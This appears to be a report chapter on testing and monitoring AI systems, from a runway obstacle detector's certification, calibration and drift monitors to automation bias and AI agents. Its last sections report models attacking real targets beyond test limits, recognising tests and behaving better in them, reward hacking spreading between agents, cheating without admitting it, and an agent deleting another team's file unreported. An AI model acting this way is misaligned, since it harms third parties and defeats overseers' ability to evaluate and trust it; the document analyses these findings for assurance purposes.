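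The middle of the W exists because the model engineers train is seldom exactly the one that runs on the aircraft. They train it on powerful computers with precise arithmetic, then often shrink it or round its numbers. A crate that scores just above the detection threshold on the training computer may score below it on the aircraft. Manual 5000.101 also tells testers to consider the effects of compression, and it uses EASA's term for checking the installed model, "inference model verification".

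EASA goes further than the manual by requiring developers to estimate how well the model will generalise, which means estimating the difference between its error rate on new inputs from the operating domain and its error rate on the training data. If the detector missed 1 obstacle in 10,000 on its training images and 1 in 1,000 on new ones, the difference would be 9 in 10,000. Mathematical bounds on this difference are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, so developers depend heavily on fresh test data.

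EASA set out this process in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2), which would include a runway detector that advises a remote pilot. A detector that lands an aircraft with nobody watching would probably belong to Level 3, which the paper doesn't cover. Like Manual 5000.101, it leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

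A concept paper isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, has been preparing a standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) that sets out a process for certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It was still a draft at the start of 2026. A developer could follow either EASA's proposed specifications or the draft standard, but would have to agree the details with the regulator case by case.

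### Standards for road vehicles

Road-vehicle standards divide the problem by the cause of the danger. Suppose a car's camera fails to detect a pedestrian. Four standards would direct engineers to different explanations:

| Standard | Edition | Question for the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Did a component fail, such as a broken camera cable or a software fault? |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Did everything work as designed, but glare hid the pedestrian? |
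| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Did the training data contain too few pedestrians in low sun? |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Does the safety case for a car without a driver deal with all of these? |

ISO 21448 fills the most important gap for AI by covering hazards that arise without a malfunction. A neural network can compute exactly what its weights specify and still produce a dangerously wrong output. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards through redesign and testing, and look for unknown ones through driving and simulation. They cannot count the unknown hazards that remain, so their safety argument has to rely on how rarely new ones now turn up.

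ISO/PAS 8800 applies this thinking to the AI component, including its data. It is a "publicly available specification", a format ISO uses to release guidance before a full international standard is ready. UL 4600 requires a safety case but sets no maximum failure rate, so a car could meet the standard with good evidence that it stays within a weak limit and still be too dangerous.

None of the four standards is law by itself. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and standards help the maker show that the vehicle meets the legal requirements. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety rules, which don't require any of these standards. If state law allowed it, a US company could put a driverless car on the road without an outside body checking its safety case.

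### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest of the civil rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Where relevant, developers must also guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

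The word "appropriate" leaves the same problem as the Pentagon's principles, but the Act adds duties that auditors can check. Developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. They must also keep a technical file for ten years, with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For most high-risk uses, though, developers assess their own compliance, so nobody independent has to repeat the tests.

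Article 15 applies to fewer systems than its wording suggests. The Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15 also does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, because they have their own EU safety laws. When the EU writes new AI rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account, and EASA's 2025 proposal is partly intended to do this. Article 15 would apply directly to an AI safety component in an electricity network, for example, but not to the runway detector.

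Under the Act, the duty was to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses it lists. In November 2025, while the supporting technical standards were still unfinished, the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A supplier's obligations in late 2026 depend on whether that change became law in time.

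### Where the demands differ

Military and civil rules ask for different evidence, and neither set is simply stricter.

| Evidence | US military | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Results on data the developer has never seen | Manual 5000.101 requires a withheld set | EASA requires separate test data, but the developer can hold them |
| Performance against an adversary who adapts | Directive 3000.09 requires it for the weapons it covers | The AI Act requires protection against some attacks, but no test by an adaptive opponent |
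| Use by ordinary crews in realistic conditions | The main purpose of operational testing | Part of approval in aviation; varies for cars |
| Soundness of each step in the learning | Testers can get data and records, but have no step-by-step objectives to check | EASA's W-shaped process |
| Estimated performance on new inputs | No required figure | EASA requires one |
| Accuracy stated to users, with signed test reports | Summaries of performance for testers and other stakeholders | The AI Act requires both |

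Some differences between military and civil testing arise because the operators do different work. An air force has to worry about an enemy who studies its detector and changes tactics each week, a problem cargo operators seldom face. Even with perfect documentation of the training process, the air force won't know how well the detector will perform against new tactics.

Other differences follow from who can refuse approval. When civil rules don't cover a new technology, such as an unattended Level 3 detector, the developer has to persuade a regulator before the aircraft can carry cargo, so the absence of a rule tends to delay use. In the US military, generative AI can enter service even though the AI test manual excludes it, because the organisation that lacks the test procedure is also the one that wants the system. Civil delays can also cause harm, when a detector kept out of use would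 have prevented collisions.

Withholding a test dataset, as the military does, looks like the easiest practice for civil regulators to borrow. EASA could photograph obstacles at a few airfields, keep the pictures secret, and run every applicant's detector on them. This would cost much less than staged landings and would quickly show whether developers had fitted a detector to their own tests. EASA would have to add new photographs regularly and limit the number of attempts to keep developers from gradually learning to pass the secret test too.

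## Keeping confidence justified during use

The runway detector can become less dependable even if nobody changes its software. Suppose a year after it passes its tests, several airfields have resurfaced their runways with pale concrete, and a local firm has started using grey crates. The remote pilots, who at first checked the video before every landing, have mostly stopped looking because the detector has never been wrong. The test results are still correct for the conditions tested, but the runways, obstacles and pilots' habits have since changed.

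### Stating uncertainty

As a safeguard, the detector can flag uncertain predictions. Its own confidence scores are a poor guide to uncertainty, but conformal prediction can turn them into sets of labels with a known error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. Suppose the detector gives each image a probability for each of four labels (clear, crate, animal and vehicle), and the engineers want the set to contain the true label 95% of the time.

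1. They collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. They score each image as 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true label. If it gave "crate" 0.7 and the image does show a crate, the score is 0.3. A high score means the detector was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For each new image, the detector outputs every label that would score 0.8 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

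If a new image gets 0.55 for clear, 0.30 for crate, 0.10 for animal and 0.05 for vehicle, the set is "clear or crate". The flight computer can then abort the landing unless the set contains only "clear".

The threshold works because a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, counting the 999 old scores and its own. In 950 of those places, its true label scores no higher than the threshold and so belongs to the set. With n examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score with this rank, rounded up:

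(n + 1)(1 − α)

The guarantee holds however bad the detector is, but a detector that guesses at random will produce sets too large to be useful.

The 95% is also only an average. As with the night landings described earlier, the sets can reach it without ever covering a small group, such as images of wet concrete or of the obstacles that appear on only one landing in 2,000.

Engineers can fix this by calibrating each group separately, with one threshold for wet concrete and another for images that contain obstacles. But Aaron Roth told the Army workshop that the groups that matter often overlap, according to the National Academies proceedings. For example, an image of a crate on wet concrete in low sun belongs to three groups. Roth described an algorithm that aims for the target coverage in every group on a chosen list, even when they overlap. People still have to write the list, so the algorithm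 doesn't protect groups they didn't think of.

Separate calibration also needs thousands of tests. To cover 99.9% of obstacles with 999 obstacle images, the engineers have to use the largest score as the threshold. Even then, there is a 37% chance that their particular images give a threshold that misses more than 1 obstacle in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 independent images, the same number as the zero-failure rule. Where that rule would reject a weak detector, calibration gives it a very lenient threshold, and the detector then treats many clear runways as possible obstacles.

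Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to software that draws a box around the runway in an image. The original boxes overlapped the runway well but seldom contained all of it. The researchers enlarged them by an average of 7 to 12 pixels on each side so that at least 70% should contain the whole runway, and between 74% and 77% did. A landing system would need a much higher target and therefore larger boxes.

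As Zouzou and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only if the calibration images match those the detector processes in use. Suppose the coating on the camera lens wears away until one true label in five scores above the old threshold. Coverage then falls from 95% to 80%, but the detector keeps producing prediction sets even though the guarantee no longer applies.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

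Operators therefore need a separate way to notice that conditions have changed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes three kinds of monitor and tries a simple version of each on runway-finding software:

- An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the specified approach.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects images with values that were extremely rare in training.
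- A model-behaviour monitor compares numbers inside the network with those it produced during correct detections.

The researchers tested them on 2,212 images of 79 runways that the software hadn't seen before. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from those two.

| Monitor | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
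|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors stopped about half the errors, mostly because they rejected many images. Rejecting the same number at random would have let through errors on 12.0% of images, compared with 10.5% for the monitors. This comparison slightly undervalues the operating-domain monitor, which should reject an approach outside the specified limits even if the software gets it right.

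The unfamiliar-input monitor did much better on some artificially altered images. In heavy fog, it reduced the share of images with undetected errors from 29.3% to 1.2%, but it rejected about 95% of all images to do so. With a medium level of "frosted" blur, it reduced the share only from 38.6% to 32.7%. The researchers conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. If the three monitors together rejected 31% of the runway detector's landings on clear runways, the rate of false reports would be about 60 times the detector's limit.

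A new kind of object is especially hard to tell from a familiar one that looks different. A crashed drone may be new to the runway detector, while a crate in low sun is only an unusual view of a familiar object. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares methods on a similar problem with everyday photographs. Given one familiar and one new object, earlier methods ranked the new one as stranger 50% to 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The paper's method did so 80% of the time.

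A monitor can make two kinds of error, false alarms and missed failures, and its guarantee may also cover only one of them. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold for robots. The method limits how often the alarm sounds during successful runs in familiar conditions. It doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch a failure, or that false alarms will stay rare in unfamiliar conditions.

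### Detecting drift

Some changes are too slight to notice in one image but show up over many. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, treats detecting these changes as a separate task, in which a monitor tracks how the data as a whole shift over time.

Drift monitors have to trade false alarms against delay. Suppose the operator adds a sensitive monitor that logs unusual images without aborting the landing. It normally logs 5% of landings, and the new pale concrete raises this to 15%. At ten landings a day, the operator could check the log in small or large batches:

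| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 logged landings in a batch of 20 | 4 months | 6 days |
| At least 11 logged landings in a batch of 100 | 2.4 years | 11 days |

The better choice depends on the risk during the delay. If the change makes the detector miss a fifth of all obstacles, about one landing in 10,000 will end in a collision. Waiting five more days adds roughly a 1 in 200 chance of a collision. Avoiding that seems well worth two or three extra false alarms a year, as long as staff can investigate each one quickly.

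*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for software that screens text for harmful content. The monitor detected a change in 694 of 800 tests (87%), with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier. The shorter of two monitoring windows found changes about seven steps sooner but raised slightly more false alarms. Many of the failures came in tests with strings of text that attackers add to fool a classifier. For one classifier, 13 of 40 such tests failed, which suggests that monitors built to notice gradual change are a weak defence against attack.

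An alarm also doesn't show how much the change has reduced the model's accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests ten methods that predict a model's accuracy on changed images without new labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial corruptions, but not for all complex real-world changes. After an alarm, the operator of the runway detector will therefore need people to label recent images or stage new landings.

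No drift monitor will quickly detect the switch to grey crates, because at ten landings a day a real obstacle turns up only about every 200 days. The operator can occasionally put out an obstacle before a landing and check whether the detector reports it. If the detector misses one grey crate in five, ten such tests with grey crates have an 89% chance of producing at least one miss.

### Fallbacks and retests

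When a monitor trips, a simpler system has to take over. For the runway detector, the flight computer could abort the landing, climb to a safe height, and wait there until someone has inspected the runway or the aircraft has to divert to a staffed airfield. Engineers can test this response by conventional means because it doesn't involve recognizing obstacles.

The monitor has to trigger the fallback while the aircraft can still abort, at least 400 metres before the nearest possible obstacle. The aircraft also needs enough fuel to divert, because haze that trips the monitor on one approach will probably still be there on the next. Once the fallback has taken over, it should stay in control until a person resets it. Otherwise, an aircraft in patchy haze could keep switching between landing and climbing.

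*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a way to reject bad outputs in flight. The software locates several points on the runway, estimates the uncertainty of each location, and calculates the aircraft's position from them. It then checks whether these redundant measurements agree with one another, using a technique adapted from satellite navigation. If the location of one runway corner is inconsistent with the others, the software can reject the result. The check relies on the runway's known shape, so the obstacle detector can't use it for crates and animals, which can be almost anywhere.

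Some changes should lead to new tests as well as a temporary fallback. The National Academies report for the US Air Force says AI models in use are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. It calls for ways to detect when a model's behaviour has changed, retrain the model, and evaluate it under both the old and new conditions. Retesting under the old conditions matters because a detector retrained to recognize grey crates may get worse at recognizing animals.

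If the software stays fixed, the operator can decide in advance which events force a retest:

| Trigger | Until the retest | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| An airfield resurfaces its runway | No unattended landings there | Staged landings on the new surface |
| The operator fits a different type of camera | No unattended landings with that camera | The full series, since the earlier results came from other equipment |
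| The drift monitor raises an alarm | A person inspects each runway before landing | Recent images with new labels, then staged landings in the changed conditions |
| Obstacles turn up more often than once in 2,000 landings | Inspections at the airfields affected | Enough extra landings to support a stricter limit on misses |
| The detector misses a real obstacle | No unattended landings anywhere | The cause of the miss, then every condition it could affect |

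The last rule is strict because a miss is strong evidence that the detector has become worse, or that it never met its limit. The requirement allows the detector to miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, but the operator should meet only one or two real obstacles in its roughly 3,650 landings a year. A detector that just met its limit would therefore have about a 1 in 550 chance of missing one in any given year. Writing the rule down beforehand helps because, after a near miss, the operator will have a commercial reason to call it bad luck.

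### Too much reliance and too little

Monitors can't prevent pilots from gradually stopping their own checks. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice when it would have helped.

A very good detector encourages automation bias because its users almost never see it fail. If a real obstacle appears every 200 days and the detector misses one in 1,000, the operator's pilots would wait more than 500 years on average for a miss. Their experience until then would lead them to believe that checking the video is a waste of time.

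*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge an aircraft from its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

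People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a modest background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

This measures willingness to defer more than error, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to accept help.

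In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
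| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser had "extensive testing and training" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to justified confidence. Cadets deferred almost twice as often to an adviser that had been tested more, but testing made almost no difference to how often the public deferred.

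The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that this includes people whose answer already matched the AI's, and who therefore weren't rejecting its advice.

### Showing people what the machine knew

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested whether context helps people spot an AI's errors. Online volunteers played a commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing path. Others first saw the conditions behind it, including satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of this group also had to answer questions about those conditions. Everyone made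 a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

The AI was always right for the first 90 participants. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, but nobody told them this. When it was wrong, people who had seen the conditions agreed with it significantly less often (p = 0.0006). Their agreement fell towards 40%, so even the best-informed group often accepted bad advice. Seeing the conditions also took more effort.

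The experiment suited this approach because the AI failed in certain weather and the extra screens showed the weather. A remote pilot who sees the sun's angle and the date of the last runway inspection may realize that glare could hide a crate during landing. The same display wouldn't help if the detector failed because of a fault in its training data.

Feigh had told the Army workshop that people trusted the AI less as they saw more context, but in the 2023 paper the fall in trust was not statistically significant. People's behavior changed more clearly than their reported trust, which is a reason for operators to measure pilots' decisions instead of relying on trust questionnaires.

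### The Patriot shootdowns

The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 are the best-known military case of over-reliance, though over-reliance was only one of their causes. On 22 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery was following its rules for self-defence. The inquiry found several contributory factors, including a failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* also lists Patriot's criteria for recognizing such missiles, its rules of engagement and its firing doctrine as factors.

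Some of those who studied the shootdowns focused on the crews. According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army's head of air defence artillery requested a review in 2004 out of concern about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argues in his 2017 report *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated (quoted in Breaking Defense).

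*Machine Failing* (2024) focuses more on how militaries buy systems and develop software. It also examines the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

For the Tornado, the second explanation seems at least as important. Most of the factors above were in place before the crew saw anything on their screens. A more vigilant crew could have prevented the shootdown only if they had information that contradicted the display and rules that allowed them to wait. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that when an organization instructs personnel, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the error is the organization's and not the result of an operator's bias.

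When deciding whether to fire, the crews also needed to know how often the system was right when it reported a threat, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. Testers usually report errors per friendly flight instead. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, of which 2, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. If there were 40,000 friendly flights during the war, those same two mistaken shootdowns would be only one per 20,000 flights.

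Teaching crews to distrust their equipment wouldn't be a safe remedy. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

### Whether training and explanations help

The West Point results suggest that training works, but they don't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't show training was the cause.

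The multi-country results suggest that a short course could backfire. If people with a modest background in AI defer to it most, an hour's introduction might make a sceptical pilot defer more. This is only a possibility, since the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone as they learned. Experience alone isn't enough either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

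Evidence on explanations is mixed too. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted users to check the system's output themselves. Explanations that were too simple or demanded too much effort could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. In the Mars experiment, making participants rate each chart of the proposed landing path had no significant effect on how well they judged the path. Seeing the surrounding conditions did help them reject bad advice, perhaps because it gave them a basis for disagreeing.

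For the runway detector, the most promising approach is to have pilots practise spotting its errors. Trainers could regularly show each pilot 40 simulated landings, with a wrong report in four of them. They would have to count missed errors and needless overrides separately. Suppose one pilot catches all four errors but also overrides 12 of the 36 correct reports, while another accepts all 40 reports. The first makes the right decision 70% of the time and the second 90%, so a single score would rank the pilot who caught no errors higher.

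## AI agents and general-purpose models

The runway detector does one job with one kind of input. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can draft orders, write software or summarise intelligence, so testers can't draw up an operational profile that covers everything people will ask of it. Developers turn the model into an AI agent by adding tools, memory and a program that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, which makes test results a weaker guide to how it will behave in use.

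In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, a group of agents for battle management and targeting. CDAO leads the project with the US military's Pacific, Southern and European commands. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems to give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The Pentagon says the agents don't select targets autonomously, and MeriTalk reports that people will supervise them. It is unclear how widely the agents have been fielded. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had not commented on their status by August.

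The department has promised "rigorous testing" of the network. An August 2026 review by Richard, Frase and colleagues, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examines how much confidence such testing can justify. The researchers extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight. They inferred this from how agents work and ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may also have better methods than the public ones.

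### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | An agent invents new sequences of actions to reach its goal |
| Specification | They know what inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specification | The list of connected tools and systems is fixed | An agent can gain tools and subagents after approval |
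| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Small differences early in a run change what follows |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Memory changes an agent's behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | An agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Combination | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents send each other free text that no tester specified |
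| Supervision | A person can follow the system and intervene in time | Agents act faster, and on more things, than one person can follow |

The review illustrates the specification problem with an agent that assigns military units and proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other removes the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins, which leaves the attackers exposed. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who sorts behaviour by type might check the harmless one and assume the other is fine. The danger depends on the timing and on what every other unit is doing, and testers cannot list all the possibilities. For example, an agent that picks one of ten actions at each step can follow ten billion different paths in ten steps.

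Stability can fail even if nobody changes the software. Suppose an agent tracks ships for a naval task group. On Monday it infers that an unidentified radar contact is probably a fishing boat, and stores that guess in its memory. By Friday, after a dozen changes of watch, officers see "fishing boat" on the display with nothing to show that it was a guess. The version number hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore the system that testers approved, but the navy wants the agent partly for its ability to retain information between watches.

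Combining agents creates faults that none of them has alone. In another of the review's examples, a planning agent assigns supply, strike and reconnaissance planning to three subagents. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan might have the attack starting on Tuesday and the strike plan on Thursday. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations. The review also cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced it less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

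Agents can also learn bad behaviour from their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. The agents could cheat by passing an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Rejecting cheats offered limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These rates depend on how tempting the tasks were, so they don't predict how often agents in a headquarters would cheat. But they are strong evidence that a rate measured on single agents can be badly wrong for a team.

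A supervisor may have too little time to check an agent's proposals. If an agent proposes 120 changes to unit assignments an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one properly, the officer can check only 30 and must approve or reject the other 90 unread. The review points out that when people approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision, and it recommends recording what operators reject and why. But a high approval rate may only mean that the agent is usually right, so testers also need to insert wrong proposals, as trainers can for the runway detector's pilots.

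### Errors over long tasks

Agents often need dozens or hundreds of steps to finish a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is:

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish 95% of 100-step tasks, an agent could afford to fail at only about one step in 2,000.

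In practice, each step depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent that misreads a map reference at step 5 may carry out the next 95 steps correctly but for the wrong village. It may also notice the mistake at step 20 and go back. If it repaired nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 would do lasting damage, and it would finish about 90% of its tasks instead of 37%.

Errors also cluster in difficult tasks. An agent that makes no errors on 90% of its tasks but fails at one step in ten on the rest has an average success rate of 99% per step. It completes all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so it finishes about 90% overall. Agents with the same average success per step can have very different success rates on whole tasks, so testers need to measure whole tasks.

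Clustering makes error bars wider too. Suppose testers run 50 of these tasks, with 100 steps each, and count 50 errors in 5,000 steps. If they treat the steps as independent, they will report an error rate of 1%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The number of independent steps that would give equally precise results is:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of steps, m is the number of steps in each task, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors in the same task are correlated. It ranges from 0, when errors are unrelated, to 1, when the steps in a task either all succeed or all fail. In this example ρ is about 0.09, so the 5,000 steps provide only as much information as 500 independent steps. The true margin of error is about 0.9 points, three times as wide as the testers reported.

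Counting each task as one trial avoids this problem only if the tasks are independent. They are not independent if the agent keeps its memory from one task to the next. Testers can reset the memory between tasks, but then they are testing a new agent, while a headquarters will use one with months of accumulated notes.

Wide error bars can make it unclear whether a design works. The review cites an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

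### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an ordinary runway detector, which cannot detect whether an obstacle is part of a test, general-purpose models often write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and this can change what they do next.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI says the attack caused no harm.

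In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation with seven models, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking, although it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when its notes included an explicit instruction not to. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

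Newer Claude models attacked less, and the newest in this experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks. But the newer models also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend). The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognising the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues think recognition may account for part of the improvement.

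A good test result is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Suppose a model attacks in 2 of 1,000 test runs, but recognises 95% of the tests and never attacks in those. Both attacks then come from the 50 runs it took to be real, so its attack rate when it believes a situation is real is about 4%, or 20 times the reported rate of 0.2%. Similarly, 2,995 test runs without an attack would include only about 150 that the model took to be real. Those 150 runs support an upper limit of 1 attack in 50 runs, instead of 1 in 1,000.

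Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or write about tests without acting differently. Some models also write that they are in a simulation when real people are using them. This could make their behaviour in use more like their behaviour in tests, but it is also dangerous, as when Mythos 5 attacked real people while writing that those people were simulated.

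When a model recognises that it is in a simulation, testers have more reason to doubt good results than bad ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. They left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trusted. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did in a separate set of simulations. Buyers therefore can't assume that a newer model is at least as well behaved as the one they tested.

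Questioning a model afterwards is a poor way to find out what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models in another series of AISI tests cheated on hacking tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Investigators need independent records of an agent's actions, as they do for the runway detector.

### Differences in how often models cheat

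Tests can still reveal large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

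Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates, so a buyer has good reason to prefer models near the low end.

Small gaps, such as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, mean much less. Repeating a scenario adds little information about others. If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence only that it cheats in fewer than 11% of similar ones.

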